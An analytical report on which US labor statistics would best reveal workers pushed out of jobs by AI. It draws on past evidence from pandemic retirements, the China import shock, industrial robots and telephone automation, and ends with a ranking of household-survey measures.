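The pandemic produced the largest recent surge in US retirements. In October 2021 there were 3.3 million more retirees than in January 2020, or 7%, according to Bloomberg News' *‘Great Retirement’ in U.S. Is Driven by Older Female Baby Boomers* (2022). People aged 65 and over accounted for the surge, while retirements between 54 and 65 changed little. In *The Great Retirement Boom* (2022), Montes, Smith and Dajon found that by October 2022 the retired share of the population was almost 1.5 percentage points above its pre-pandemic level. This increase explained nearly all of the remaining shortfall in labor force participation, when unemployment was below 4%. They judged that more than half of it was "excess" retirements, beyond what aging and earlier trends would have produced.

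On balance, few of these retirements seem to have been reversed. The number of excess retirees appeared to be falling in 2023, but it reached a post-pandemic record in December, when there were about 2.7 million more retirees than a model by Miguel Faria-e-Castro of the St. Louis Fed predicted (Fortune, 2024). Labor force participation among people aged 65 and over had risen for two decades before the pandemic, then dropped sharply and has been flat since (Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 2025).

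Some people did go back to work, as some retirees always do. In 2021 Jun Nie and Shu-Kuei Yang of the Kansas City Fed found that the retired population had grown mainly because fewer retirees than usual were returning to work, while the number of workers entering retirement had not risen much. Anyone tracking only moves from work into retirement would have missed most of the increase.

Economists have linked the surge to fear of infection, rising asset prices, government payments and the downturn. Technology had little to do with it. If a similar surge happened now, many people would probably blame AI.

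### Who counts as retired?

The CPS has no objective test of retirement and relies on what people report, often with one household member answering for the others. A 63-year-old who lost her job and gave up looking might call herself retired, disabled or out of work, and her answer could change from one month to the next. Claiming a pension doesn't prove that someone has retired either, because people can draw Social Security while they work.

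Sanzenbacher's results suggest that a count of retirements could miss people who leave the labor force. Exits from the labor force rose by an estimated 0.28 points, as much as unemployment did, but almost none of that rise appeared under "retired". The estimate is not statistically significant, so exits may not have risen at all.

Aging causes the opposite error, making retirement rise when nobody's behavior has changed. Take 1,000 people aged 55 and over, half of them under 65. Suppose 20% of the younger half and 80% of the older half are retired, which makes 500 retirees. If 50 people move from the younger group to the older one and the two percentages stay the same, the number of retirees rises to 530. To remove this effect, analysts calculate how many retirees to expect:

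expected retirees = sum over all ages of (population at that age × usual share retired at that age)

Only retirements above the expected number could be a sign of displacement, and the size of that excess depends on the baseline. Older people had been working longer and longer before 2020, so a baseline that continues that trend predicts fewer retirees, and gives a larger excess, than one that keeps the 2019 shares fixed. In *The Aftermath of the Pandemic Retirement Boom*, Fang, Mohnen and Lee expect aging to keep lowering participation among older Americans, so adjusting for aging will remain necessary.

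### Retirements as a warning

The CPS provides monthly data on moves from work to retirement, which can be broken down by occupation, but the sample is small. The survey follows roughly 10,000 workers aged 55 and over from one month to the next. If they retire at a rate of 13% a year, about 110 would retire in a given month, and chance could easily change that number by 20 in either direction. The effect that Coile and Levine found for a five-point rise in unemployment would add only nine retirements. Analysts would need to pool about a year of data to detect it, and longer to compare occupations.

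Social Security retirement claims, like disability applications, have no sampling error. Coile and Levine recount that in May 2009 the program's chief actuary reported claims about 10% above what demographics would predict. But unemployment had reached about 9% by then, so the slump was already well known. The claims data don't include occupation, and someone who stops working at 57 can't claim retirement benefits for five years. News can also affect claims, which jumped in early 2025, probably in part because staff cuts at the Social Security Administration made people anxious about their benefits.

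Buyouts could give the earliest signal, since an employer may offer them before it cuts any jobs. But the United States has no official count of them, and press reports mostly cover large employers and often give the number of offers without the number of people who accepted. Employers may also offer buyouts for reasons unrelated to AI, as the federal government did in 2025, when about 150,000 employees accepted its offer to resign.

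Labor force exits between ages 55 and 60 look like a more promising warning sign than total retirements. In Coile and Levine's data, retirement at those ages did not respond to recessions or the stock market, and the pandemic surge in retirements was concentrated among people over 65. A sustained rise in exits among workers in their late fifties in AI-exposed occupations would therefore have fewer explanations other than AI. The count would have to include everyone who left the labor force, even those who didn't call themselves retired.

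## How long did it take to notice the workers who left after trade and automation shocks?

The surge of Chinese imports into the United States is a good test of how long job losses can go unnoticed, because economists have since measured them in detail. The surge began in the early 1990s, sped up after China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and leveled off around 2010. The study that drew wide attention to the damage in local labor markets did not circulate as a draft until 2011, and it appeared in a journal in 2013.

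### What the national figures showed

*The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) reports that annual US imports from China rose from $26 billion to $330 billion between 1991 and 2007, adjusted for inflation. Over the same period, the share of working-age Americans with a manufacturing job fell by a third, from 12.6% to 8.4%.

The national unemployment rate gave little sign of lasting damage. It averaged 4.0% in 2000, rose to 6.0% in 2003 after a recession, and fell to 4.6% in 2006 and 2007. The prime-age employment-population ratio recovered less fully. It averaged about 81.5% in 2000 and 79.9% in 2007, mostly because more people were outside the labor force. But the ratio alone could not identify imports as the reason.

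Few economists were looking for local damage, because most expected workers to move between industries and regions, which would spread the losses thinly. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) gives the example of a furniture factory that closes in North Carolina. On the old view, its workers would end up little worse off than service workers with similar skills in Houston or Miami. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) reports that many economists and policymakers stayed optimistic for nearly two decades after China's export boom began.

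### Comparing local areas

The 2013 study divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most people both live and work. It then measured how much each zone's industries competed with Chinese goods:

exposure = sum over industries of (zone's share of national jobs in the industry × growth in US imports from China in that industry) ÷ all jobs in the zone

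Suppose furniture imports from China grow by $10 billion, and a zone with 100,000 workers has 2% of the country's furniture jobs. Furniture then adds $200 million, or $2,000 per worker, to the zone's exposure. A zone with just as many factory workers, but in industries where China exports little, would have almost no exposure.

Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more of a product, which helps domestic producers too and would make the damage look smaller than it was. Autor and colleagues therefore predicted each industry's import growth from China's sales to eight other rich countries. This isolates the growth that came from China's increasing capacity to export, unless demand for the same products was rising in all the rich countries. As a check, they looked for factory job losses during the 1970s and 1980s in zones that later faced Chinese competition, and found little sign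 of them.

### Where the lost employment went

An extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade lowered a zone's employment-population ratio by 0.77 percentage points compared with less exposed zones. Manufacturing accounted for 0.60 points of the decline. Other employment accounted for the rest, and although its fall was not statistically significant, other local employers had not made up for the lost factory jobs.

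Unemployment accounted for 0.22 points of the fall in employment and nonparticipation for 0.55, or about 70%. Among people aged 50 to 64, nonparticipation accounted for 84%. The fall in employment was nearly three times as large for people who had never attended college as for those who had.

For every ten fewer people employed, about one more was on disability insurance, despite the program's medical screening. Government payments rose by $58 per resident for every $1,000 of imports per worker. Disability insurance accounted for $8.40 of this, unemployment benefits for $3.42, and Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for workers who lose their jobs to imports, for only $0.23. Most of the rest was medical, retirement and welfare spending. Some of these estimates are imprecise, but anyone tracking only unemployment benefits and Trade Adjustment Assistance would have missed most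 of the increase.

These results help explain why the national unemployment rate was a poor warning. Imports from China grew by about $1,840 per worker between 2000 and 2007. If the local effects add up across the country, this growth left an extra 0.4% of working-age people unemployed and an extra 1.0% outside the labor force. Autor and colleagues attribute only about half the variation in import growth to China's export capacity, and counting only that half lowers these estimates to 0.2% and 0.5%. Even the larger unemployment estimate is about 0.06 percentage points a year, while the business cycle was moving the unemployment rate by as much as a point a year.

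### The damage after imports leveled off

The 2021 follow-up found that employment in the exposed zones did not catch up after 2010, as it should have if workers had only needed time to adjust. By 2019 import competition had lowered the share of working-age people in manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points, and the share with any job had fallen by 86% as much. Income per person was also still lower. The damage was worse in zones that had few college graduates or depended on a narrow set of industries.

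The effects of other local shocks have lasted as long. Autor and colleagues found that employment rates in coal-mining areas were still depressed more than 25 years after the industry's decline began in 1980. Places that the Great Recession hit hardest still had lower employment ten years after it ended.

The 2025 study followed individual workers through employers' records from 2000 to 2019, which made it possible to separate the recovery of places from that of people. Its estimates compare zones that differ by one standard deviation in exposure:

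| Effect of greater exposure since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs per 100 initial working-age residents | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs per 100 initial working-age residents | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs per 100 initial working-age residents | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment-population ratio, in percentage points | −1.4 | −1.0 |

By 2019 the exposed zones had gained jobs relative to others, yet a smaller share of their residents seemed to be working. Both can be true because the population had also grown. If a zone with 1,000 working-age residents and 700 jobs gains 45 residents and 21 jobs, its ratio of jobs to residents falls from 70% to 69%. The 95% range for the 2019 estimate of the ratio runs from about −2.1 to +0.2, so the ratio could have fully recovered by then.

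Most of the new jobs went to new workers. Young adults who had been children in 2000 took many of them, as did immigrants starting their first US job. The growth was in relatively low-paying industries, including retail, restaurants, schools and parts of health care. Factory workers who moved into other industries account for less than 15% of the lost manufacturing jobs. A payroll count for one of these zones would have shown a recovery even though few of its former factory workers had taken the new jobs.

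Among people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000, greater exposure lowered the employment rate by almost one percentage point by 2010. Most of this gap had closed by 2019, but many of these workers were in lower-paying industries, and they had become less likely to take a job in another zone. The gap may have closed partly because the study drops people once they turn 65, so its 2019 figures cover only those who were 45 or younger in 2000. Those figures leave out older workers who lost their jobs and never worked again.

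Autor and colleagues found that manufacturing shrank mainly because fewer young people entered it, especially US-born white men without a college degree. Existing factory workers moving into nonemployment explain about a third of the contraction in the first few years and almost none of it by 2019. Layoff statistics would have missed much of this decline.

How lasting the displacement looked therefore depended on the measure. Job counts recovered after about a decade, but the employment rate recovered slowly if at all, and many of the workers who lost their jobs never found others as good.

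### The dispute over method and scale

*Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2022) examines when the exposure measure gives a valid comparison, and it challenges the size of the 2013 estimate. The 2013 study combined the 1990s and the 2000s and assumed that having a large manufacturing sector affected a zone equally in both periods. But both Chinese imports and the general decline of manufacturing sped up in the 2000s, so some of the job losses it attributed to imports could have had other causes. When Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel allowed for this, the estimated effect on manufacturing employment fell from 0.60 to 0.27 percentage points per $1,000 but remained statistically significant.

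Autor and colleagues respond that such refinements leave the basic conclusion about regional employment unchanged. Their two follow-ups also avoid this problem because they measure all changes from around 2000 instead of combining two decades.

The second paper, by Borusyak, Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2022), concerns migration. The earlier studies found that few people left the exposed zones, but the places they would normally have moved to were often losing factory jobs at the same time. If only one region were losing jobs, workers might be more willing to move than the earlier estimates implied.

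Another objection, from the American Enterprise Institute's *You Autor Know*, is that the studies mainly show how some areas fared relative to others, not the overall effect of trade with China. If a factory town loses 1,000 jobs and cheaper imports create 1,000 jobs spread over the rest of the country, the comparison still shows a large effect even though the national total is unchanged. Autor and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that economic models estimate a small overall gain for the country from the trade.

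Areas that competed with Chinese goods lost manufacturing jobs relative to other areas, and other local work did not replace those jobs for about a decade. That finding has held up, but the number of jobs lost nationally is much less certain. Early warning depends mainly on the local comparison, because a widening employment gap between exposed and unexposed areas is a signal even if the national total is unknown.

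### Accounting for the fall in employment since 1999

Imports were only one possible reason why fewer Americans were working. The employment-population ratio for everyone aged 16 and over fell from 64.3% in 1999 to 60.4% in 2018. Abraham and Kearney (2020), in *Explaining the Decline in the US Employment-to-Population Ratio*, first separated the effect of aging from changes within age groups:

change in ratio = sum over groups of (initial population share × change in group's ratio) + (change in share × gap between group's initial ratio and the overall ratio) + (change in share × change in group's ratio)

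The middle term measures aging, which by itself would have lowered the ratio by 3.8 points, the size of the whole decline. Lower employment among people aged 16 to 54 took off another 2.7 points, while higher employment among older people added 1.6 and the last term added 1.0. Those gains roughly offset the loss among younger people in the headline figure, so the change that mattered for displacement was visible only in the figures by age.

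Abraham and Kearney then ranked the causes of the declines within age groups, with Chinese import competition and industrial robots at the top. Wider use of disability insurance mattered less but was "not inconsequential", and higher minimum wages and the growing number of people with prison records made modest contributions. They left several other possible causes unranked for lack of evidence, including child care problems, opioid use, better video games and other home entertainment, and occupational licensing.

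The size of each contribution is uncertain. For each cause, they multiplied an estimate of its effect from earlier research by how much the cause had changed since 1999, and they describe the result as a "plausible guess". The estimates for imports and robots come largely from comparing local areas, so doubts about the national total apply here too. The causes also overlap, because without disability benefits, fewer of the workers displaced by trade would probably have left the labor force. The same person can therefore count toward both causes.

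### Industrial robots

The best-known US estimate of robots' effect on jobs comes from *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020). It uses much the same method as the import studies, comparing commuting zones between 1990 and 2007 by how quickly their industries were adopting robots. To separate the spread of the technology from US conditions, it uses robot adoption by the same industries in Europe.

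One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered a zone's employment-population ratio by about 0.4 percentage points relative to other zones. The estimated national effect, which allows for gains elsewhere such as cheaper goods, was a fall of 0.2 points in the ratio and 0.4% in wages. The United States added about one robot per 1,000 workers over the period, which implies a loss of roughly 400,000 jobs. Carmakers installed the most robots, so the estimate could partly reflect other troubles in car-making areas, but the results were similar when the study treated that industry separately.

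Research on other countries has reached different conclusions:

- Graetz and Michaels (2018) studied industries in 17 rich countries from 1993 to 2007. Robots raised productivity and had no significant effect on total employment, though they reduced the share of work done by low-skilled workers.
- In Germany, Dauth and colleagues found that each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, and that growth in services made up for them. The loss fell on young people whom manufacturers no longer hired.
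- Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito found that as robots became cheaper in Japan, employers took on more people as well as more robots.

Differences in method explain some of the disagreement, but robots may also have had different effects in different countries. German and Japanese manufacturers, for example, export heavily and could more easily expand when their costs fell. The US estimate therefore doesn't establish a general rule for how automation affects employment.

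Recognition was slow here as well. Acemoglu and Restrepo's data end in 2007, and their first widely circulated draft appeared in 2017.

### Telephone operators

Telephone switching is a clearer case because the technology replaced one job, one city at a time. In 1920, operating a switchboard was among the most common jobs for young American women. Over the next two decades, AT&T installed equipment that let callers dial numbers themselves, and by 1940 the equipment served more than half of the US network.

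*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares 261 smaller cities that had switched to dial telephones by 1940 with similar cities that had not. After a switch, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as telephone operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. These jobs had made up about 2% of the group's employment. Because turnover was high, the change may have eliminated a first job for as many as 10% to 15% of the women in the most affected age groups.

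Employment among the next generation of young women did not fall, as more of them became typists and secretaries or worked in restaurants, and there was no evidence of substantially lower wages. Much of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The recovery was weaker in cities dominated by manufacturing and during the Great Depression, when demand for workers was lower generally.

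Women who were already operators did worse. Ten years later they were less likely to be working than operators in cities that had kept manual switchboards, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Older operators were especially likely to have left the workforce.

To find this out, Feigenbaum and Gross had to follow the same women from one census to the next. Many had changed their names when they married, so the researchers matched census records to family trees on a genealogy website. Their results appeared about 80 years after the events. Anyone watching the employment rate of young women at the time would have seen no sign of harm from automation, because the rate covered the next generation, not the women who had lost their jobs.

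This is almost the reverse of the German robot results, in which new entrants were harmed and existing workers mostly were not. A warning system that tracks only one of these groups could miss the harm entirely.

### Which statistic would have warned first

The earliest warning of job losses from Chinese imports would probably have come from local job counts by industry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles these every quarter from employers' unemployment insurance tax reports and publishes them about half a year later. Trade figures by product come out monthly. By around 2004, an analyst combining the two could have seen that places making furniture, textiles and toys were still losing jobs while the rest of the economy was growing again.

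Even in the national data, the share of working-age people in manufacturing, which had risen during the expansions of the 1970s and 1980s, kept falling during the expansion that began in late 2001. Factory jobs ordinarily disappear in recessions, so a decline that continues through a recovery is much better evidence of a lasting change.

Industry job counts do not show whether people found other work. The analyst could have checked this by dividing the total number of jobs in each area by its working-age population. The annual data needed existed throughout the 2000s, and the 2021 study used similar figures. The local unemployment rate would have been a weaker signal, because only about 30% of the lost employment showed up as unemployment.

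A warning in 2004 would have come about seven years before the first draft of the 2013 study. Four-fifths of the rise in import exposure between 2000 and 2012 had happened by 2007. If the damage became entrenched around 2010, when imports leveled off and employment rates in the exposed areas failed to recover, a 2004 warning would have given about six years of lead time, while the actual lead time was zero. That warning would have required someone to think of comparing exposed and unexposed places, which few economists were doing at the time.

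For telephone operators, the earliest warning would have been the number of young women in the occupation, which fell as soon as a city automated its telephone exchanges. For AI, tracking employment by occupation also seems better than tracking it by place, because office work is spread across many more areas than furniture making was. But a shrinking occupation does not establish lasting harm. The drop in operator numbers was a correct warning of trouble for existing operators, but it would have been a false alarm for the young women who became secretaries instead.

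## Which household survey measures catch people who stop looking or never start?

Most of the fall in employment caused by Chinese imports showed up as a rise in nonparticipation, which the unemployment rate does not measure. CPS interviewers still ask people outside the labor force whether they want a job, when they last looked for one and what they are doing instead, and economists have built several measures from the answers.

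### The broader unemployment rates

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes six unemployment rates each month, U-1 to U-6. U-3 is the official rate. The definitions and figures below come from the bureau's *Table A-15. Alternative measures of labor underutilization* (2026).

| Rate | Whom it adds to the rate above it | May 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-3 | (official rate) | 4.3% | 4.3% |
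| U-4 | Discouraged workers | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| U-5 | Other marginally attached people | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| U-6 | Part-time workers who want full-time work | 7.8% | 8.1% |

A person is marginally attached if she wants a job, could take one and has looked in the past 12 months but not in the past four weeks. Discouraged workers are marginally attached people who stopped looking for a reason to do with the job market, such as believing that there are no jobs for them. Each group from outside the labor force enters both halves of the fraction:

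U-5 = (unemployed + marginally attached) ÷ (labor force + marginally attached) × 100

Over the year to May 2026, the official unemployment rate did not change, while U-5 rose by 0.2 percentage points and U-6 by 0.3. This would happen if people gave up looking for work, but changes this small could also be due to chance.

The 12-month limit is a serious drawback for detecting lasting displacement. U-5 excludes a bookkeeper who last applied for a job 13 months ago, even if she would start work tomorrow. If AI pushed many people out of work permanently, U-5 could rise for a year and then fall back without any of them finding a job.

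Most people outside the labor force who want a job don't meet the search and availability requirements to be counted as marginally attached. In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 5.7 million such people who wanted a job, but only 1.7 million were marginally attached and 441,000 were discouraged. Counting all 5.7 million as unemployed would have raised the unemployment rate from the official 4.1% to 7.3%.

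U-6 has a different problem, because the largest group it adds is people who have jobs. The number working part time because they couldn't find full-time work was 5.3 million in December 2025, up 980,000 over the year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. By August 2026 it had fallen to 4.4 million, with 414,000 of the drop in that month. A change of 0.9 million moves U-6 by about half a percentage point. Employers might well cut hours before they cut jobs, but U-6 mixes that signal with the number of people who have stopped looking.

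The number of people outside the labor force who want a job is also unsteady. It was 6.2 million in December 2025, up 684,000 over the year. In the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, *Not in Labor Force* (2026) gives 6.05 million for June 2026, 5.75 million for August and 6.02 million for October. The rise after August roughly reversed the fall just before it, so it does not by itself show a wave of withdrawals.

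Whether people say they want a job also depends on what work they think they could get. A translator who believes AI has eliminated translation jobs may say she does not want a job, even though she would have said yes if she thought those jobs still existed.

### Counting everyone without a job

About 100 million people outside the labor force say they do not want a job. They are individually unlikely to start work in a given month, but there are so many of them that they supply most of the people who move from outside the labor force into work. In 2014 the economists Andreas Hornstein, Marianna Kudlyak and Fabian Lange proposed a Non-Employment Index that takes this into account, and the Richmond Fed publishes it. The index includes every person without a job but gives some groups more weight than others:

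index = sum over groups of (weight × people in the group) ÷ population × 100

weight = group's past rate of moving into work ÷ the same rate for people unemployed for up to 26 weeks

A person who has recently started looking for work counts as 1. People outside the labor force who want a job count as roughly 0.5, and retired and disabled people count as about 0.1.

These weights suit the index's original purpose of measuring how much labor employers could still draw on, but they are less suited to detecting displacement. A laid-off 58-year-old who calls herself retired adds only a tenth of a person to the index, although she may be the least likely to work again. The weights also come from past averages, so they would not adjust if AI made it harder for a whole group to return to work.

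The prime-age employment-population ratio needs no such judgments, because every worker who loses a job and stays out of work lowers it by the same amount. Its weakness is that it averages over about 130 million people. Suppose AI eliminates 5% of the jobs in occupations that make up a tenth of prime-age employment, and half of those workers find other jobs. Starting from November's 80.7%, the ratio would fall by:

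80.7 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.2 percentage points

That is about 260,000 people out of work, and few analysts would notice a change of that size in one month's report. Other trends can also hide it. For example, more women in this age group have been working in recent years, which pushes the ratio up. Calculating the ratio separately by sex and by whether people have a degree would reveal these offsetting changes, but the samples would be smaller.

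### Reasons for leaving and monthly moves

Interviewers also ask people outside the labor force to describe their situation, for example as retired, disabled, in school or caring for family. The answers help show where displaced workers have gone, but they describe what people are doing now and may not show why they stopped working. If a laid-off analyst starts looking after her father, the survey will probably record her as caring for family.

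Monthly flows measure exits from the labor force more directly. A household takes part in the CPS for four months, leaves for eight and returns for another four, so up to three-quarters of the sample is the same from one month to the next. By matching the interviews, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates how many people moved between employment, unemployment and nonparticipation. In a typical recent month, between four and five million people moved directly from employment to nonparticipation, and a similar number moved the other way.

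The main advantage of flows is that the earlier interview records the person's occupation. The survey collects a last occupation for only a small share of people outside the labor force, so a single month's data cannot show how many of them used to be programmers. Sanzenbacher used matched interviews to compare older workers' exits by AI exposure. However, the samples quickly become small. Beech (2026) points out in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* that the monthly figures are hard to narrow to a single occupation, such as computer programmers.

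Recording errors also distort flows much more than totals. If interviewers wrongly classified 1% of the country's 163.6 million workers as outside the labor force in one month, they would create 1.6 million false exits, about a third of the usual number. In 1986 James Poterba and Lawrence Summers showed that such errors make people appear to move between employment, unemployment and being outside the labor force far more often than they do. If error rates stay constant, they raise the measured flows without creating a trend, so a sustained change in the flows is more informative than their level.

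Moves from unemployment to nonparticipation include people who give up looking for work, but the rate of these moves can fall even when job losses are heavy. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin found in 2015 that unemployed people become less likely to leave the labor force in recessions, because more of them have just lost steady jobs and are determined to find another. Direct moves from work to nonparticipation are more relevant to AI, since they include people who never look for another job.

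Every other January, a supplement to the CPS measures job displacement directly. It can reach people who lost a job and stopped looking, so it is useful for confirming displacement. But a worker displaced in February, just after one supplement, could not be counted until the next one, almost two years later.

### People who never start

Comparisons by occupation miss a graduate who cannot find a first job, because she has not left any occupation. They may also misclassify her. If she worked in a café as a student, the survey can record her last job as food service, which has low AI exposure, although she is applying to be a junior analyst.

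One solution is to score what people studied. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, start with the jobs that recent graduates of each major held before AI became widespread:

exposure of a major = sum over occupations of (share of its recent graduates in the occupation × the occupation's AI exposure)

If 60% of a major's graduates became accountants, with a score of 0.8, and the rest took jobs scoring 0.3, the major's exposure would be 0.6. Everyone with that major gets that score, including people who have never worked. The monthly CPS does not ask about majors, so Orr and colleagues use the American Community Survey, a much larger household survey that publishes results only once a year.

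Other graduates are hard to detect because they count as students or as employed. Some start a master's degree because they can't find a job, and others drive for a ride-hailing company. Many more have ordinary jobs that don't require a degree. *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates* (2026) puts this last group, the underemployed, at 41.5% of recent graduates in early 2026, slightly lower than before. EPI's *Class of 2026* (2026) finds a slight increase over three years. Underemployment is so common in normal times that its level gives little warning, and neither change suggests a sudden shift.

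### The graduates of summer 2026

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) is the most direct test so far of whether AI is keeping new graduates out of work. Fairlie and Wu reasoned that firms tend to cut hiring before laying anyone off, and that 2026 might be the first year workplace AI was widespread enough to have a detectable effect. They used CPS interviews with people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's as their highest degree and were no longer enrolled.

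Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, because new graduates have just started looking for work. Comparing June with March would show a jump every year, so Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with the four previous summers.

The rate was 7.3% in summer 2026, up a full point from 6.3% in 2022 but down half a point from 7.8% in 2024, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). Whether the rate rose or fell therefore depends on the starting year. Fairlie and Wu did not pick a single one because economists disagree about when AI use became widespread and the pandemic had distorted the earlier figures.

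A recession or a hiring slump would raise graduate unemployment even without AI. To allow for this, they compared recent graduates with two other groups: graduates aged 30 to 49, and people of the same age without a degree. The estimate is a difference between two changes:

effect = (change in recent graduates' unemployment rate) − (change in the comparison group's rate)

For instance, if the rate rose by 1.0 point for recent graduates and 0.4 points for older ones, the effect would be 0.6 points. They found no statistically significant rise relative to either group.

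They then widened the definition of unemployment to include the "sidelined unemployed", their term for graduates who said they wanted a job but were not actively looking. These graduates might be moving house after college or might not have begun to search. Including them adds nearly two percentage points to the graduates' unemployment rate, so the official rate misses a substantial group. But the wider rate did not rise significantly in summer 2026 either, which is evidence against the idea that the official rate missed an increase because discouraged graduates were not counted.

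Finally, they tested whether unemployment in 2026 was related to an occupation's AI exposure or to how easily people can do the work from home. They found some evidence of a link with remote work. This fits the view of the Harvard economist David Deming, who says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release and suspects remote work. But many jobs that people can do from home are also highly exposed to AI, so the two are hard to separate.

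Two known biases make the result more convincing. The first is the choice of ages. Berger's *Measuring Grad Unemployment Properly* shows that weak hiring has raised unemployment mostly at ages 18 to 22 for people without degrees, and from 23 onward for graduates, because graduates start looking later. A comparison that begins at 22 leaves out most of the increase among non-graduates, which makes the problem look specific to graduates.

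Changes in participation create the second bias. InContext's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, from Indiana University, concludes that the advantage is shrinking probably less because graduates are struggling than because of a long-term shift in labor force participation among young people without degrees. Suppose 800 of 1,000 young non-graduates are in the labor force and 64 of them are unemployed, a rate of 8%. If 26 of the unemployed stop looking, the rate drops to 4.9% (38 out of 774), and graduates seem to lose much of their advantage although nothing has changed for them. Both biases would tend to produce a false rise in graduates' unemployment relative to non-graduates', but Fairlie and Wu still found no rise.

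Other features of the study could have hidden a real effect. It excludes graduates who enrolled in further study, and it counts those in jobs below their training as employed. The survey probably reaches only one or two thousand people in this group each month, so the study could have missed a moderate rise. The study also leaves out anyone with a higher degree. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) finds that, since early 2022, unemployment has risen most sharply among the youngest people with advanced degrees, though the samples are small and noisy. Federal hiring freezes and delayed research grants may explain much of that rise.

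Fairlie and Wu call their work descriptive. Their results make a large rise in graduate unemployment by August 2026 unlikely, but cannot rule out a shift toward worse jobs or longer study.

### Three false alarms

The million-person fall in the labor force was probably an artifact of January's new population estimates, because the bureau scales up the survey's answers to match them. Suppose 62% of adults are in the labor force in both December and January, but the Census Bureau lowers its estimate of the adult population by a million in January. The labor force count then drops by 620,000, even though nobody has left it. The participation rate stays the same if the revision affects all groups equally, but it falls if the people removed from the estimate were mostly of working age.

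The experimental series that removes this break shows a gain of 337,000, but even that is provisional. Berger notes that new population estimates are due within weeks and could show that the labor force shrank after all.

Comparing months within the same calendar year avoids the break but can still produce false alarms. The participation rate fell by half a percentage point between January and August, equivalent to about 1.4 million people, but had regained more than half of that by October.

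The second false alarm is a rise in how long unemployed people have been looking for work. In November, median unemployment duration reached 12.2 weeks, a five-year high, and the share of the unemployed who had been looking for at least 27 weeks reached 28.0%, the highest since December 2021. Berger explains that almost all of the past year's fall in unemployment was among people who had been looking for 14 weeks or less. The number looking for longer hardly changed, so their share of the unemployed rose.

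The median duration of unemployment can rise when the job market improves and fall when people give up looking. Suppose ten people have been looking for work for 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 16, 24, 32 and 40 weeks, so the median is 11 weeks. If the first three find jobs, the median rises to 16, although nobody has searched any longer. If the last three give up instead, it falls to 8, which would look like an improvement.

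U-1, the share of the whole labor force that has been unemployed for 15 weeks or more, avoids the first error but not the second. It rose from 1.5% in May 2025 to 1.8% in January 2026 and was still 1.8% in May 2026. Long-term unemployment therefore worsened in 2025, well before the median reached its high.

The third false alarm is aging. Marketplace's *Unemployment falls to 4% — but not because there’s more jobs* (2026) attributes the smaller labor force partly to retirements and slower immigration. If about 65% of people just below 65 participate in the labor force and about 20% of those above it do, then the overall participation rate falls by 0.2 points when half a percent of the adult population passes that age. Prime-age figures remove most of this effect.

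### Missing answers and a missing month

The share of households answering the survey fell from close to 90% in the early 2010s to below 70% by 2024. Nonresponse makes every estimate noisier, and Beech warns that it may also make the sample less representative. The bureau's weights correct for differences in characteristics such as age and sex, but they cannot fully correct the estimates if people without work refuse more often than similar people with jobs.

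Missing responses affect estimates of flows more than totals, because measuring a flow requires matching a person's answers from two consecutive months. The CPS also samples addresses, so it does not follow people who move. Graduates who move back in with their parents and laid-off workers who leave expensive cities drop out of the matched sample just as their situations change.

Because of the federal government shutdown, there was no household survey in October 2025, and for November the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) could publish only the change since September. The November unemployment rate was first published as 4.6% and later revised to 4.5%. Jeffrey Roach of LPL Financial attributed the increase to people entering the labor force rather than to layoffs (Fortune, 2025). Matching people's interviews from one month to the next is the natural test of that explanation, but without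 October data it can't be done for September to October or October to November. It will also be impossible to match October 2026 interviews with those of a year earlier.

### Ranking the measures

All these measures come from the same interviews and most appear at about the same time, so they differ mainly in which exits they catch and how often they give false signals. The table uses the same 1,000 adults as before, now all of prime age, of whom 770 work and 30 are looking for work. Twenty lose their jobs and stop looking. Six of them still want a job. Three of those six are marginally attached, and one of the three is discouraged. The other 14 call themselves retired or disabled. The figures exclude anyone who was already in these groups.

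| Rank | Measure | Change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prime-age employment-population ratio | −2.0 points | Gives no reason and averages over all occupations |
| 2 | Flows from work to nonparticipation, by former occupation | About 11% more exits in a year | Recording errors and small samples |
| 3 | Unemployment rate including everyone who wants a job | +0.8 points | Depends on what people say they want |
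| 4 | Non-Employment Index | +0.4 points | Gives least weight to those least likely to return |
| 5 | U-5 | +0.5 points | Drops people 12 months after their last search |
| 6 | U-6 | +0.5 points | Swings with part-time work |
| 7 | U-4 | +0.2 points | Covers only discouraged workers |
| 8 | U-3, the official rate | +0.1 points | Leaves out everyone who has stopped looking |

The figure for flows assumes that 2% of workers leave the labor force in an ordinary month. The Non-Employment Index ranks above U-5 despite its smaller response because it does not drop people who have gone a year without looking for work. The ranking excludes stated reasons because they are more useful for explaining exits than for detecting them.

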